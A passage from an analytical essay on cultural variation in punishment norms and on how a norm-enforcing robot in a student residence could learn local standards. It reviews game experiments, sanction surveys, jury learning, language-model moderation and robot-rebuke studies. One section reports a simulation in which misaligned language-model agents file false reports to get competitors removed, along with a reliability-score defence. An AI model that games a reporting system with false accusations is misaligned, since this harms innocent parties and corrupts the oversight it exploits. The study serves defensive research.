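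Henrich and colleagues found a similar spread in the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject an unfair offer, leaving both with nothing. Fewer than 15% of people in five populations would reject an offer of a tenth of the money, compared with more than 60% in four others.

These results concern the threshold for punishing. Player 3 could choose only whether to impose a fixed penalty, so the game can't show whether the Gusii would prefer harsher penalties than the Hadza or would just punish milder selfishness. Punishing also cost Player 3 money, so a Hadza player who kept his coins may still have thought the selfish player deserved to lose some. The third-party raters in Kim and Phillips's proposal would pay nothing to call a sanction too weak, so populations might differ less in which sanctions they rate as fitting than they did in the game.

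Some of this variation may come from what children learn. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The experiment found similarities in how third-party punishment develops and how social norms influence it. Children who learn norms in the same way can still form very different views on punishment, because the norms around them differ.

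### Acts that only some communities punish

In the ultimatum game, some people also punished generosity. In six of the 14 non-student populations, people became more willing to reject offers as the offers rose above half the money. In two of those six, around half or more of the participants rejected an offer of all the money. Henrich and colleagues argue that confusion is unlikely to explain this. A robot designer in Missouri would probably not think to list excessive generosity as a violation.

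*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) directly studied the punishment of cooperative people. It recruited 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston and Copenhagen to Istanbul and Muscat. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor, who therefore lost 0.6 tokens. But if everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. In one version, players could punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

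Students in every city punished free riders, meaning people who had contributed less than the punisher. The differences between cities were small and only weakly significant (P = 0.059). Students in some cities also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, sometimes as harshly as they punished free riders, while students in other cities hardly ever did. These differences were large and highly significant.

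Students contributed less in cities where they punished cooperative players more (a rank correlation of −0.90). Average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in one city to 90% in another. In five of the 16 cities, the opportunity to punish made no significant difference to cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of cooperative players in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people more readily excuse tax evasion and fare dodging.

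Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely explanation in most of the cities. Players who lost tokens to punishment in one round spent more on punishing cooperative players in the next. Some may also have resented cooperative players for making them look bad. Players could have either motive without believing that the cooperative player did anything wrong. A robot that learned its standard by copying these players might therefore penalise a resident who washes everyone's dishes. Asking uninvolved people what punishment is fitting might avoid this.

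### The form of the response

*Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of how people want others to respond to minor wrongs. The researchers surveyed 22,863 people, about four-fifths of them students, using ten scenarios. In one, somebody depleted a shared resource. In four, somebody did something out of place, such as singing in a library or listening to music on headphones at a funeral. In the other five, somebody responded to another person's behaviour, perhaps too harshly, as when a man became physically aggressive towards someone who had insulted his mother. Participants rated how appropriate each behaviour was, and then how appropriate it would be to make an angry remark, gossip about the person, avoid them in future, or do nothing.

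Eriksson and colleagues first asked whether people think worse behaviour deserves more of a response. For each country, they calculated the correlation across the ten scenarios between how appropriate people found the behaviour and how appropriate they found each response. The first column of figures gives the average correlation. The other columns show how much people approved of each response, on a scale from 0 to 5, and how that approval varied with a country's median income.

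| Response | Correlation with appropriateness of the behaviour | Average approval | Correlation with median income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry remark | −0.77 | 2.61 | −0.36 |
| Gossip | −0.67 | 2.40 | 0.58 |
| Avoidance | −0.39 | 2.02 | −0.37 |
| Doing nothing | 0.57 | 2.67 | 0.45 |

In almost every country, the worse people considered the behaviour, the more they approved of all three sanctions and the less they approved of doing nothing. This suggests that some form of proportionality is widespread. But the correlations compare approval with each country's own view of how bad the behaviour was, so two countries could rank the ten scenarios differently and both have a correlation of −0.77 for doing nothing.

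Countries disagreed about which response was best, with an angry remark rated highest in 26 countries and doing nothing rated highest in the other 31. Among those 31, the highest-rated sanction was gossip in 17, an angry remark in 13, and avoidance in Thailand. The split may overstate the disagreement, because the average ratings for an angry remark and for doing nothing were only 0.06 apart.

To separate people's views of a response from their views of the behaviour, Eriksson and colleagues used a statistical model:

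R(s,c,i) = R(c) + b₁N(s,c) + b₂N(s,c,i) + error

R(s,c,i) is how appropriate person i in country c finds a response in scenario s. N(s,c,i) is how appropriate the same person finds the original behaviour, and N(s,c) is the country's average rating of that behaviour. R(c) is therefore the country's approval of the response, adjusted for how bad people thought the behaviour was. A designer could use the same method in the residence to find out why some residents want the robot to keep quiet.

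By this measure, countries that approved more of gossip tended to approve less of physical confrontation, with a partial correlation of −0.72 after controlling for approval of doing nothing. Gossip was also less popular where people approved more of avoidance (−0.57) or angry remarks (−0.50). Part of this pattern is an artefact, because Eriksson and colleagues adjusted each person's ratings to have the same average, so a higher adjusted rating for one response meant lower ratings for others. A second method of adjustment produced a similar pattern, so the artefact probably doesn't explain all of it. Approval of physical confrontation was only weakly correlated with approval of angry remarks (0.14).

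These results are evidence against describing communities as simply strict or lenient. Two communities could be equally willing to express disapproval, but people in one might confront the offender while people in the other talk about him to their friends. The robot's single scale, from a private word to suspension, cannot represent that difference.

Preferences about sanctions were fairly consistent across kinds of violation. Approval of gossip in the scenario about the shared resource correlated at 0.92 with approval of it across the five main scenarios. The correlation was 0.79 for angry remarks but only 0.29 for doing nothing. The residence could therefore learn something about how people want the robot to respond to insults by asking about dirty dishes, but it would need to ask separately when they want it to stay silent.

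The study has limits. It used convenience samples, mostly from universities in large cities, so a country's figure may not describe its farmers or pensioners. Most of the violations were minor, and Eriksson and colleagues say that people approve less of doing nothing as violations get worse. The scenarios were also hypothetical, although participants reported using a sanction more often in countries where people approved of it more (correlations from 0.40 to 0.60).

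The survey covered only sanctions that people use on each other, and these correspond poorly to a robot's options. The only spoken response to the offender was an angry one, so the survey can't show how many people would prefer a calm private word. Reporting someone to the residence office is like gossip in that it tells a third party about the offence, but unlike a friend, the office can suspend the offender.

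### Who should respond

Researchers have much less evidence about who people think should impose a sanction. Jones and colleagues note in their discussion of Newman's data that people from different cultures might agree that an act is wrong, and even on how serious it is, but disagree about whether the state, the family or someone else should punish it. This is a reason not to treat a shared ranking of wrongs as support for any particular regulator.

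Doing nothing was a popular response in Eriksson and colleagues' study, which fits the idea that bystanders often have no duty to act. But participants didn't compare a bystander with a parent, a friend or an official, so the result can't show whether they wanted somebody else to act instead.

The data on gossip are more suggestive. People approved of it more in individualistic countries. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that where social circles overlap closely, the listener is more likely to be close to the offender, which may make gossip less appropriate. In the residence, some people might accept a report to a distant office but object if the robot told the offender's roommate, while others might feel the reverse. A survey that asked only about "reporting" would not detect this difference.

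### Disagreement within communities and the three positions

People disagree about punishment within communities as well as between them. In Henrich and colleagues' third-party game, differences between populations accounted for 38.2% of the variation in people's thresholds for punishing, and differences within populations accounted for the other 62% or so. In the ultimatum game, the share between populations was 34.4%. If 38.2% is typical, the root-mean-square difference between two people from different populations would be only about 27% larger than between two people from the same population, because √(1 / 0.618) ≈ 1.27.

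Eriksson and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They found that differences between countries tended to be much larger than those between cities in the same country, or between students and non-students. Both findings can be true because Eriksson and colleagues compared group averages, and two cities can have the same average even if the people in each disagree sharply. They also note that they couldn't measure differences between urban and rural areas or between social classes.

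Emotions account for some of the disagreement between individuals. Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues (2024), in *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures*, analysed responses from 17,774 people in 56 of the countries. People who felt anger or disgust at a violation were more likely to approve of confrontation, avoidance and, to a lesser extent, gossip. The link was stronger in societies that value individual autonomy and among individuals who value it. A robot that collects ratings just after an insult will therefore get different answers from angry people than from calm ones, even if they all grew up in the same town.

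The variation within populations is a problem for a robot that applies the standard of the offender's or the victim's community. Even if it correctly identifies the visitor as someone from B, that is fairly weak evidence of what he personally would consider a fitting response. His standard might be closer to the average in A than to the average in B. The standard of the place depends less on such guesses, because the residence can ask the people who live there.

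Supporters of one standard everywhere can cite the shared ranking of clear wrongs. A company could reasonably program every robot to treat a beating as worse than a shove, and a shove as worse than taking someone's milk. The evidence for a universal ranking that included insults is much weaker, and it does not establish a universal scale of severity. Eriksson and colleagues' results also make it hard to defend using the same response in every country, since a robot that always confronted people would do so in places where most would rather it did nothing.

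The pluralist view fits this evidence better because it can combine a common ranking for the core with local choices about severity and form. It also needs communities to agree on what is excessive, and the evidence for that agreement is weaker. In Eriksson and colleagues' survey, physical confrontation had the lowest average approval of any response, at 1.80, although the figure comes from different scenarios and isn't strictly comparable. Approval varied considerably and was higher in poorer countries and in those with less gender equality. A ban on robots that use force would probably be popular in most places, but its defenders should not claim that everyone already agrees with it.

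None of these studies measured how often communities' acceptable ranges overlap, which is what the pluralist most needs to know. They may show that one country prefers an angry remark and another prefers silence, but not whether people in both would accept a private word. Henrich and colleagues asked each Player 3 to decide in advance about every possible gift, and the residence could use a similar method. It could describe several wrongs to each resident and ask which of the robot's responses would be acceptable for each one. With forty residents, this would take an evening. The answers would probably show that people from the same country want different things, and the robot would then have to represent those differences rather than just adopt the most common answer.

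## Whether a machine can learn a community's standard without adopting only its majority's

The robot has to learn the residents' differences before it can represent them. The formula in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* can't do this, because it scores a rebuke by how many points the rebuke moves its listeners towards S_a, the actual severity of the violation, and somebody has to supply S_a first. If twelve residents believe that an insult's severity was 3 and hear a rebuke that conveys a 6, the rebuke scores 36 if the actual severity was 6 and −36 if it was 3.

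Wen and Williams suggest that a robot could learn S_a from human data. But if S_a is what every listener already believes, there is nothing to correct and no rebuke can score above zero. If listeners disagree, the designer has to decide which of them is right, and the formula then counts the other listeners' standard as a misconception. Suppose 70 people think the insult was a 2 and 30 think it was a 7. With S_a set at 2, a rebuke that conveys a 2 scores 30 × 5 = 150 from correcting the 30. With S_a set at 7, a rebuke that conveys a 7 scores 70 × 5 = 350 from correcting the 70.

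### Seventy raters and thirty

The third-party ratings that Kim and Phillips propose can also favour one group. Suppose 100 residents rate the robot's responses to public insults on the scale from the three-community example, where 2 is a private word, 4 a public rebuke and 6 a report to the office. Seventy residents want a 2 and thirty want a 7, and each accepts anything within 1 point of their preference. After every case, the robot raises the sanction by the share who answered "too weak" minus the share who answered "too strong".

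If the robot starts at 5, the 70 call the sanction too strong and the 30 call it too weak, so it changes by 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The same thing happens in the next four cases, which brings the sanction down to 3. The 70 are now content, but the 30 still answer "too weak", so the sanction rises to 3.3. That is more than the 70 accept, so it falls to 2.9. The sanction then keeps repeating the sequence 3.0, 3.3, 2.9, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1, 2.7, which averages exactly 3. A robot that started at 0 or at 10 would end up in the same cycle.

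Here is where the sanction settles for other mixtures of residents, if the robot adjusts it in small enough steps:

| Residents who want 2 | Residents who want 7 | Where the sanction settles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Anywhere from 1 to 3, depending on where it started |
| 70 | 30 | About 3 |
| 51 | 49 | About 3 |
| 49 | 51 | About 6 |
| 30 | 70 | About 6 |

The 30 dissenters move the sanction from the 2 that the majority wants to the 3 that it will tolerate. But 49 dissenters would move it no further, and if two more people then changed their minds, the sanction would double from 3 to 6. The strength of people's views doesn't affect the sanction either, since the 30 would give the same answers whether they wanted a 5 or a 10. Averaging everyone's preferred number would give 3.5 and take account of strength, but it would also reward people who exaggerate, as the thousand-person example showed.

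If the house needs a single sanction and every resident has an equal say, a result that 70 people accept is easier to defend than one that 30 accept. But after a thousand cases the robot has only one number, about 3, and a warden who looked it up couldn't tell that the house contains two standards. The warden would conclude that residents wanted something between a private word and a public rebuke, which is nobody's first choice.

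### Who answers and who gives up

The robot responds to the majority of the ratings it receives, which may not reflect the majority of residents. If only a third of the 70 residents in the majority take the time to submit ratings, about 23 of them are counted against the other 30, and the sanction settles near 6. Low participation would then leave most residents living under a standard they find far too harsh.

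Dissenters can also disappear from the data. Someone who has answered "too weak" to fifty sanctions and seen no change has little reason to answer again. If all 30 stop, the robot receives ratings only from people who are satisfied, and nothing in those ratings indicates that it should change. People who moved out because of the insults don't rate the sanctions either, though their opinion of the robot's leniency would be useful.

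The robot asks for ratings only after it has punished someone, so it never finds out whether it should have punished a remark that it let pass. A robot that starts by ignoring jokes about accents could therefore keep ignoring them for years, even if every resident found them offensive. It could also ask about remarks it didn't punish, but then it would have to describe incidents to people who had not witnessed them, which would embarrass the victim and spread the remark.

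The raters' own interests are another problem, even when the offender and the victim are excluded from rating. In a house where everyone knows everyone, most raters will be friends with someone involved. Removing names before asking for ratings would help, at least for incidents that few people saw.

### False reports and honest dissent

Raters can also answer dishonestly, and in the example this helps the majority more. If the 70 call everything above 2 too strong, the sanction settles near 2, and the 30 lose the one point they had gained. The 30 can't exaggerate in return because they already answer "too weak" every time. They would need more raters, and 41 fake accounts would be enough to give them a majority and raise the sanction to 6.

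Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied more ruthless gaming, among AI agents rather than people. They simulated three settings in which language-model agents compete: marketing products on social media, running rival chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Agents could report each other for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the simulation. To make half of the agents misbehave, the researchers either trained them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations or prompted them to win by any means.

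In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed false reports against their competitors, and the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake setting, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest, because an agent that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everybody, including the agent that reports it. A resident who wants a neighbour's larger room also has a selfish reason to report him, regardless of what he said.

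Their best remedy gives each agent a reliability score that determines how much its reports count. In the basic version, an agent with v valid reports and f false ones has a score of

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

so everyone starts at 2/3. An agent could keep a decent score by mixing true and false reports, so the stronger version makes each false report cost more than the one before, replacing f with k(1 + 2 + … + f). Across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, this version came first or second in 11. A small language model checks the reports, but only once the combined scores of those who reported an agent reach 2/3.

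A residence could adopt this system to stop malicious reports, but it might silence honest dissenters as well. Ye and Steinhardt's agents all have the same written norms, and a report is false if the checker finds no violation of them. Suppose the residence's checker uses the majority's standard. A woman from the minority reports five remarks that she sincerely considers insulting, and the checker rejects all five. With k = 3, the scores would be:

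| Reports so far | Checker accepts all of them | Checker rejects all, basic version | Checker rejects all, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Then somebody calls her a slur that the majority would condemn too. Her report now counts for 2/48, so sixteen residents with her record would have to report the slur to trigger a check. The system treats her like someone who had lied five times. If the same scores were also used to weight residents' ratings of sanctions, people who share her standard could become most of the house without changing what the robot does.

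Reliability scores are useful when reports concern facts. A witness can be wrong or lie about whether a man used a particular word, and a recording or another witness may settle it. But disagreeing with the majority about how serious the word was is no sign of unreliability. The residence could score people only on the facts and give their judgments of severity full weight. It could also test good faith without assuming a right answer, by checking whether a rater judges the same remark more leniently when a friend makes it.

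### What language models expect people to do

A designer with too few raters might start from a language model's predictions of how people respond to wrongdoing. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such predictions in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. They built a dataset, NormReact, from 450 everyday norm violations and asked 871 raters in the United States how observers would respond and how they should. The observer could be a relative or close friend of the violator, a more distant acquaintance, or a stranger. They put the same questions to six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B. Newer models may do better.

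The raters' expectations depended heavily on the relationship. They expected relatives and close friends to do nothing about 22% of the time, acquaintances 38% and strangers 60%. Verbal or physical confrontation made up about 35% of the responses they expected from relatives and close friends, but only 8% of those they expected from strangers. Rai and colleagues take this to mean that strangers often lack the standing to intervene, so that speaking up would itself break a norm.

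The models predicted too many sanctions, mostly gossip and verbal confrontation, where people expected inaction. When the researchers asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The researchers also tested how well the models predicted whether an observer would impose any sanction, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed sanctions and false alarms. The models' average was at least 0.69 for relatives and close friends but 0.48 for strangers.

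So a robot built on one of these models might not adopt the majority's standard either, and might be harsher than most of the people around it. The models' answers about emotions also varied less than people's did, so a designer who used a model in place of missing raters would probably underestimate how much the residents disagree.

The study doesn't show how a robot should behave, because none of the observers was a robot. Residents may want a robot to keep quiet most of the time if they see it as a stranger, but expect it to act if they see it as staff. All the raters were in the United States, and some scenarios had only three, so two people could determine the "human" answer. The researchers gave the models no description of a particular community and did not vary the wording of their questions. They add that people tend to overestimate how readily others enforce norms, so the models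 may be even further from what observers really do.

### Modelling each rater separately

Some systems try to keep disagreement in the data instead of averaging it away. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes an early one, which detects toxic comments online. Usually, several people label each comment and the machine learns to predict the majority's label. Jury learning instead predicts how each rater would label a new comment. Whoever runs the system then chooses the jury's makeup, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws raters who fit that description, predicts their answers and combines them into a verdict.

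Gordon and colleagues compared the predictions with the raters' real answers on a scale from 0 to 4. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, was off by 0.90 on average, and jury learning was off by 0.61. Jury learning helped most with Black raters, for whom the standard classifier did worst, reducing the average error from 1.12 to 0.65.

A version given the raters' groups but not their identities had an error of 0.81. Group membership accounted for 0.09 of the total improvement of 0.29, or just under a third, and the rest came from treating raters as individuals. Henrich and colleagues likewise found that people within a population differ a great deal about punishment. A robot given only each resident's country of origin would miss most of what it could learn from their own ratings.

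The method still needs someone to choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to do so and could analyse the choices of 16. The proportion of non-White members in their juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, which was 74% White. The new juries changed 14% of the system's decisions, which shows that the choice of jury matters but not that the new decisions were better.

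In the example with 100 residents, a jury of six people from each group would average (6 × 2 + 6 × 7) / 12 = 4.5, while a jury of eight and four would average about 3.7. Neither group would accept either sanction, and choosing between the juries raises the same question about weights as any other way of pooling votes. The advantage for the house is that somebody has to make the choice openly. Gordon and colleagues also describe a way to find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. If a warden saw that replacing two jurors would turn a private word into a public rebuke, he would have a good reason to look at the case himself.

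They also suggest that the jury could vary with the subject, with more women judging misogynistic comments and more people from racial minorities judging racist ones, so that it includes people who are likely to understand the harm. But if the jury also sets the penalty, the robot comes closer to enforcing the victim's standard, with all its difficulties. The residence could let such a jury judge how much a remark hurt and let the whole house decide what sanction fits that degree of harm.

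Predictions about individuals are weakest for people who have given few ratings, because the system fills the gaps with data from similar raters. Gordon and colleagues warn that it can rely too heavily on that data and erase unusual views. Their data came from thousands of raters, and a residence has perhaps a hundred. The robot could easily mistake a new resident with an uncommon standard for a typical one, so it should ask her before it predicts her answers.

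Feng and colleagues model cultures rather than individual raters in their 2025 system of "cultural experts". They report that the system raised its cultural alignment score from 0.208 to 0.820. The score measures how many of the chosen experts come from cultures the system itself identified as relevant. It doesn't measure whether anyone from those cultures agrees with the answer, or whether the system captures disagreement within them.

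### Moderating by a community's own rules

Many communities have written down some of their standards, so a designer could give a language model those rules and ask it to apply them. Online forums offer the best evidence about this approach. On Reddit, volunteer moderators run thousands of forums called subreddits, each with its own rules.

Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits over five years. In about one case in seven, moderators disagreed about whether to approve or remove a post or comment. Automated bots took part in nearly half of the disputed actions, and when a bot acted first in a dispute, it nearly always removed the post or comment. One bot removed a comment that began "fellow europoor here", apparently from a European joking about himself, because "europoor" was on a list of racist words. A human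 moderator, unlike the filter, could recognise that people may use such a word about themselves without insulting anyone.

Alipour and colleagues then tested six language models, giving each one the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, had an F1 score of about 0.61 on cases that human moderators had settled without dispute. Where moderators had disagreed, it scored 0.51, roughly what guessing would achieve. The models did not see the conversation around each comment, so they lacked some of what the moderators knew. The sample consisted mainly of political and controversial subreddits that had chosen to publish their records, and calmer communities might be easier to moderate.

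*Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) describes a method for working out the criteria that moderators really apply. It also reports that models with written instructions were only moderately accurate and had more trouble with rules specific to one community than with widely shared rules against incivility and hate speech. The models therefore do worst where communities differ, which is a problem for anyone who wants local standards. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that better models won't entirely solve this, because a written prompt can't fully control what a model does.

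Even a model that predicted every decision correctly might learn the wrong people's standard. Alipour and colleagues counted the last action in each case as the right answer. When one human moderator reversed another, the one who prevailed had on average moderated for 51 days longer. They interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones, which may well be true. But it also means the models' target was the judgment of a few senior volunteers, who may differ from most members. Complaints about moderators and their policies were a main theme in the disputed comments.

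In the residence, a robot that learned from the warden's decisions would have the same limitation. It might learn the standard of one unelected person rather than that of the majority or minority of residents. A method like the one in *Decoding the Rule Book* could help by turning past decisions into criteria that residents can read. If the criteria showed that the robot treated any mention of C's religion as an insult, people from C would know what to object to.

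### Sentencing data from Sabah and Sarawak

A Malaysian sentencing tool shows how a standard learned in one place might reach another. The judiciary developed it with the company Sarawak Information Systems and connected it to the electronic court system of Sabah and Sarawak, two states on the island of Borneo. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian criminal justice* dates its first use to February 2020, in a magistrates' court in Kota Kinabalu. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reports that it covered only drug possession and rape at first, and describes the project as an effort to achieve parity in sentencing. Officials emphasise that the tool guides judges and doesn't replace them.

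The developers trained the tool on cases from 2014 to 2019. MalaysiaNow (2022) reports that they removed race as a variable to address concerns about bias. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, considered such measures valuable but insufficient, and thought five years of data somewhat limited. Removing race doesn't remove other information that may be related to it, such as a defendant's address or occupation. In the cases the institute analysed from the two states, judges followed the tool's recommendation only a third of the time.

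Sabah and Sarawak were part of a nationwide pilot of AI sentencing tools. The Star's *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) describes a defence lawyer in Sabah who was taken aback when a court used the tool to help sentence his client. The University of Sydney's *Exploring AI in criminal justice* (2025) reports that Malaysia has been gradually introducing the tools across the peninsula, where most Malaysians live. If the developers did not retrain the software on peninsular cases, the Borneo standard went with it, but these accounts leave that unclear. This is therefore a possible, not proven, example of local data governing people elsewhere.

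If the peninsular courts do use the older data, a judge in Kuala Lumpur could receive a recommendation based on what judges in Kota Kinabalu usually did. That might be reasonable if the two places punish drug possession alike, but someone would have to check. Retraining on peninsular cases would fix this mismatch, but the data would still record judges' decisions rather than the public's views. A tool that aims at parity also tends to recommend the usual sentence, so a minority of judges who had good reasons for being more lenient would have little effect on it.

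The residence could make a simpler version of this mistake by buying a robot that had learned from another house. The other house's standard would look like a factory setting to the residents. The seller should at least have to say where the ratings came from, and the residents should be able to discard them.

### Rehearsing cases with the residents

Wen and Williams propose participatory design, in which community members help design the robot, as one way to learn which norms the community follows. They also point out that people from the same culture can hold different moral beliefs, and that a robot would need to know when to look for common ground and when to leave differences alone.

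Malle and colleagues describe a "norm learning game" that designers could adapt for this purpose. The robot proposes what it would do in a situation, and teachers from the community where it will work correct it. This happens in text or virtual reality, so the robot's mistakes harm nobody. The robot can also compare the teachers' answers, point out inconsistencies and ask for clarification, which might lead people to notice biases in their own norms and discuss them. Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the complete system when they published it in 2020.

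A version of the game adapted to punishment would avoid several problems with ratings after the event. The robot could ask about remarks it would normally ignore, and residents could judge them without knowing who was involved. It could ask everyone for the lowest and highest sanction they would accept, instead of asking whether a sanction was too weak or too strong. In the example with 100 residents, it would learn that 70 accept anything from 1 to 3 and 30 accept anything from 6 to 8. Since these ranges don't overlap, it could refer serious insults to the warden from the first day instead of settling on a sanction of 3.

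The choice of teachers still matters. If designers pick ten of the 100 residents at random, they will include at least one of the 30 about 98% of the time. But if only five residents hold a particular view, a random ten will miss all of them about 58% of the time. A house of this size can invite everybody. A larger community could start with a random sample and then ask associations of newcomers or religious minorities to send members. Once the robot has enough ratings, it could also look for residents whose answers consistently differ from the rest in the same way, which would reveal a group of five without asking anyone's nationality.

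## Whether people accept a robot that follows their norms

Kim and Phillips predict that residents would heed a robot whose sanctions they consider fitting, because they would see it as fair, then as legitimate, and then as worth obeying. Since groups differ on which sanctions are fitting, this prediction gives designers a practical reason to follow local norms, regardless of which standard is morally right.

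Kim and Phillips based this chain of predictions, published in 2021, mostly on research about people punishing people. No later experiment appears to have tested the whole chain with a robot. A good test would need two communities with different standards, such as the imaginary Houses A and B. In each house, half the residents would live with a robot that used House A's scale and half with one that used House B's. After a term, researchers would measure whether residents thought the sanctions were fair, thought the robot was entitled to impose them, and did what it told them. If local fit matters, each scale should get better results on these measures in its own house.

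The test would also have to measure legitimacy carefully. Kim and Phillips use the sociologist Mark Suchman's definition, under which an entity is legitimate if people generally see its actions as proper within some socially constructed system of norms. A robot that residents see as following their norms already meets much of that definition, so part of the prediction would be true by definition. Researchers should therefore ask residents directly whether the robot should be punishing people at all, since someone can think an offender deserved a rebuke but that it should have come from a person.

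### Matching the rebuke to the wrong

Each existing experiment tests a single link in the chain. According to *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, participants in the 2019 experiment by Jackson, Wen and Williams viewed the robot less favourably when the harshness of its answer to an unethical request didn't match the severity of the violation. This supports the first link, but viewing a robot favourably is not the same as thinking it fair. Kim and Phillips also point out that further research would have to test how people judge a robot that punishes one person for wronging another.

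In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) studied the wording of such answers. Thirty-one people from a university community each played a member of a team made up of two humans and a robot. While the human teammate was out of the room, the participant asked the robot to do something improper: hand over the teammate's payment code, fake the team's time, agree that the teammate was unqualified, or help with a harmless prank. The robot had four possible replies, and each participant saw all sixteen combinations of request and reply.

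Two of the replies copied ways people soften criticism. In one, the robot called the participant "friend" and hinted that the request could get them both into trouble. In the other, it only expressed surprise. The remaining two replies were direct. The robot either said bluntly that the request was wrong or apologized formally and then reminded the participant that "on this team, we don't ask such things." Participants considered the direct replies more effective and more appropriate.

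In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment online with 200 people, 188 of them North American. Each person watched four short videos and rated them on seven-point scales. In the last column of the table, 4 means the reply was as harsh as the request was wrong, and a lower number means it was too polite.

| Robot's reply | Effectiveness | Appropriateness | Harshness compared with the wrong |
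|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusal | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.75 |
| Formal reminder | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
| Friendly hint | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.39 |
| Vague surprise | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.35 |

Participants rated the formal reminder as the most appropriate response but the furthest from proportionate. They rated the blunt refusal as the closest to proportionate. These ratings fit poorly with Kim and Phillips's prediction, but they don't refute it, because appropriateness isn't the same as fairness. They do suggest that people may want a robot to be gentler than the offender deserves. Mott and colleagues mention that participants may grant robots less social power than humans, which would explain why a blunt robot seems to overstep.

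The replication also tested whether people would find harsher replies more proportionate for worse requests and gentler replies more proportionate for milder ones. The data were about 22 times more likely under statistical models without this effect than under models that included it. Mott and colleagues suspect that their four requests covered too narrow a range of wrongs. They still recommend "bounded proportionality," which means adjusting the harshness of a reply to the violation but using only direct language, though their results support the direct language much better than the adjustment.

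The formal reminder was also the only reply that appealed to the team's own rule. A designer who favours local norms could similarly have a robot in the residence say that people in this house don't insult each other. But the reminder also included an apology and formal wording, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these features made it popular.

### Worries about power and surveillance

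At the end of the replication, participants were asked what else they would want to know if they were evaluating the robot in a real workplace. About 65 of the 200 wanted to know about the circumstances, including how severe the violation was, the relationships in the team and whether the person had done this before. About 20 asked about the data the robot collected or who would see it. Seventeen mentioned its ability to enforce norms on people, 16 asked whether the organisation had given it power over the workers, and about 15 mentioned its creators' values or biases. One participant asked whether the robot reports bad behaviour to anyone else.

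The question invited people to list missing information, so these counts don't show how many would object to such a robot. But wording the robot's rebukes better would not resolve any of these worries. The residents might approve of every rebuke and still object to the robot after learning that the residence office keeps the recordings.

Some of the participants' wishes also conflict. One participant thought a harsher reply would be justified if the person had a history of improper requests, but that the robot should otherwise be polite. A robot can consider that history only if it remembers what each person has said, which participants worried about surveillance might not want. Making sanctions more proportionate could therefore make the robot less acceptable. Mott and colleagues conclude that designers should put such ethical concerns ahead of finding the most fitting reply.

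### Whether offenders change their behaviour

Kim and Korman (2022), in *Treading lightly toward behavior change*, studied people who offend without meaning to. They asked 151 Americans to imagine being a white guest at a university banquet who hands an empty glass to a black student, mistaking him for a waiter when he is there to receive an award. Participants then watched a video in which a robot responded. In one version, the robot said that the guest surely hadn't meant to offend, but that the student was the award winner. The other two versions added an explanation, either that the guest could seem prejudiced or that the student could feel unwelcome. Participants rated how comfortable they would feel and how likely they would be to make a similar mistake again.

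Participants who felt more uncomfortable thought they were less likely to repeat the mistake when the robot only corrected it, but more likely to repeat it when the robot also explained how the student might feel. Kim and Korman suggest that discomfort may have meant shame in the first case and anger in the second, though they didn't measure either emotion. If they are right, a designer can't treat an offender's comfort as a sign that a rebuke has worked. The evidence is weak, because participants were predicting their own behaviour in an imagined scene. People who are open to correction may also have felt more comfortable whatever the robot said.

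In Jois and Wagner's exoskeleton experiment, which measured real behaviour, participants complied less often with the robot than with the experimenter. The same software determined when punishment was due in both groups, and the experimenter could punish only when the software called for it. If appropriate punishment were enough to make people comply, the groups should have complied about equally. Jois and Wagner suggest that people may not grant a robot the social authority to punish.

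Another possible explanation is that participants had more chances to disobey the robot, because they made about two more mistakes per round when it punished them and so received more punishments. If everyone obeyed each order with a probability of 0.87, whoever gave it, they would comply fully in about 76% of rounds with two punishments (0.87²) but only 57% of rounds with four (0.87⁴). The actual figures were 75% for the experimenter and 53% for the robot. The numbers of punishments are invented, but the difference of two is close to what the experiment found, so people may have respected the robot's orders almost as much as the experimenter's. The comparison was also unplanned, and its statistical test (p = 0.036) treated two rounds from the same person as independent.

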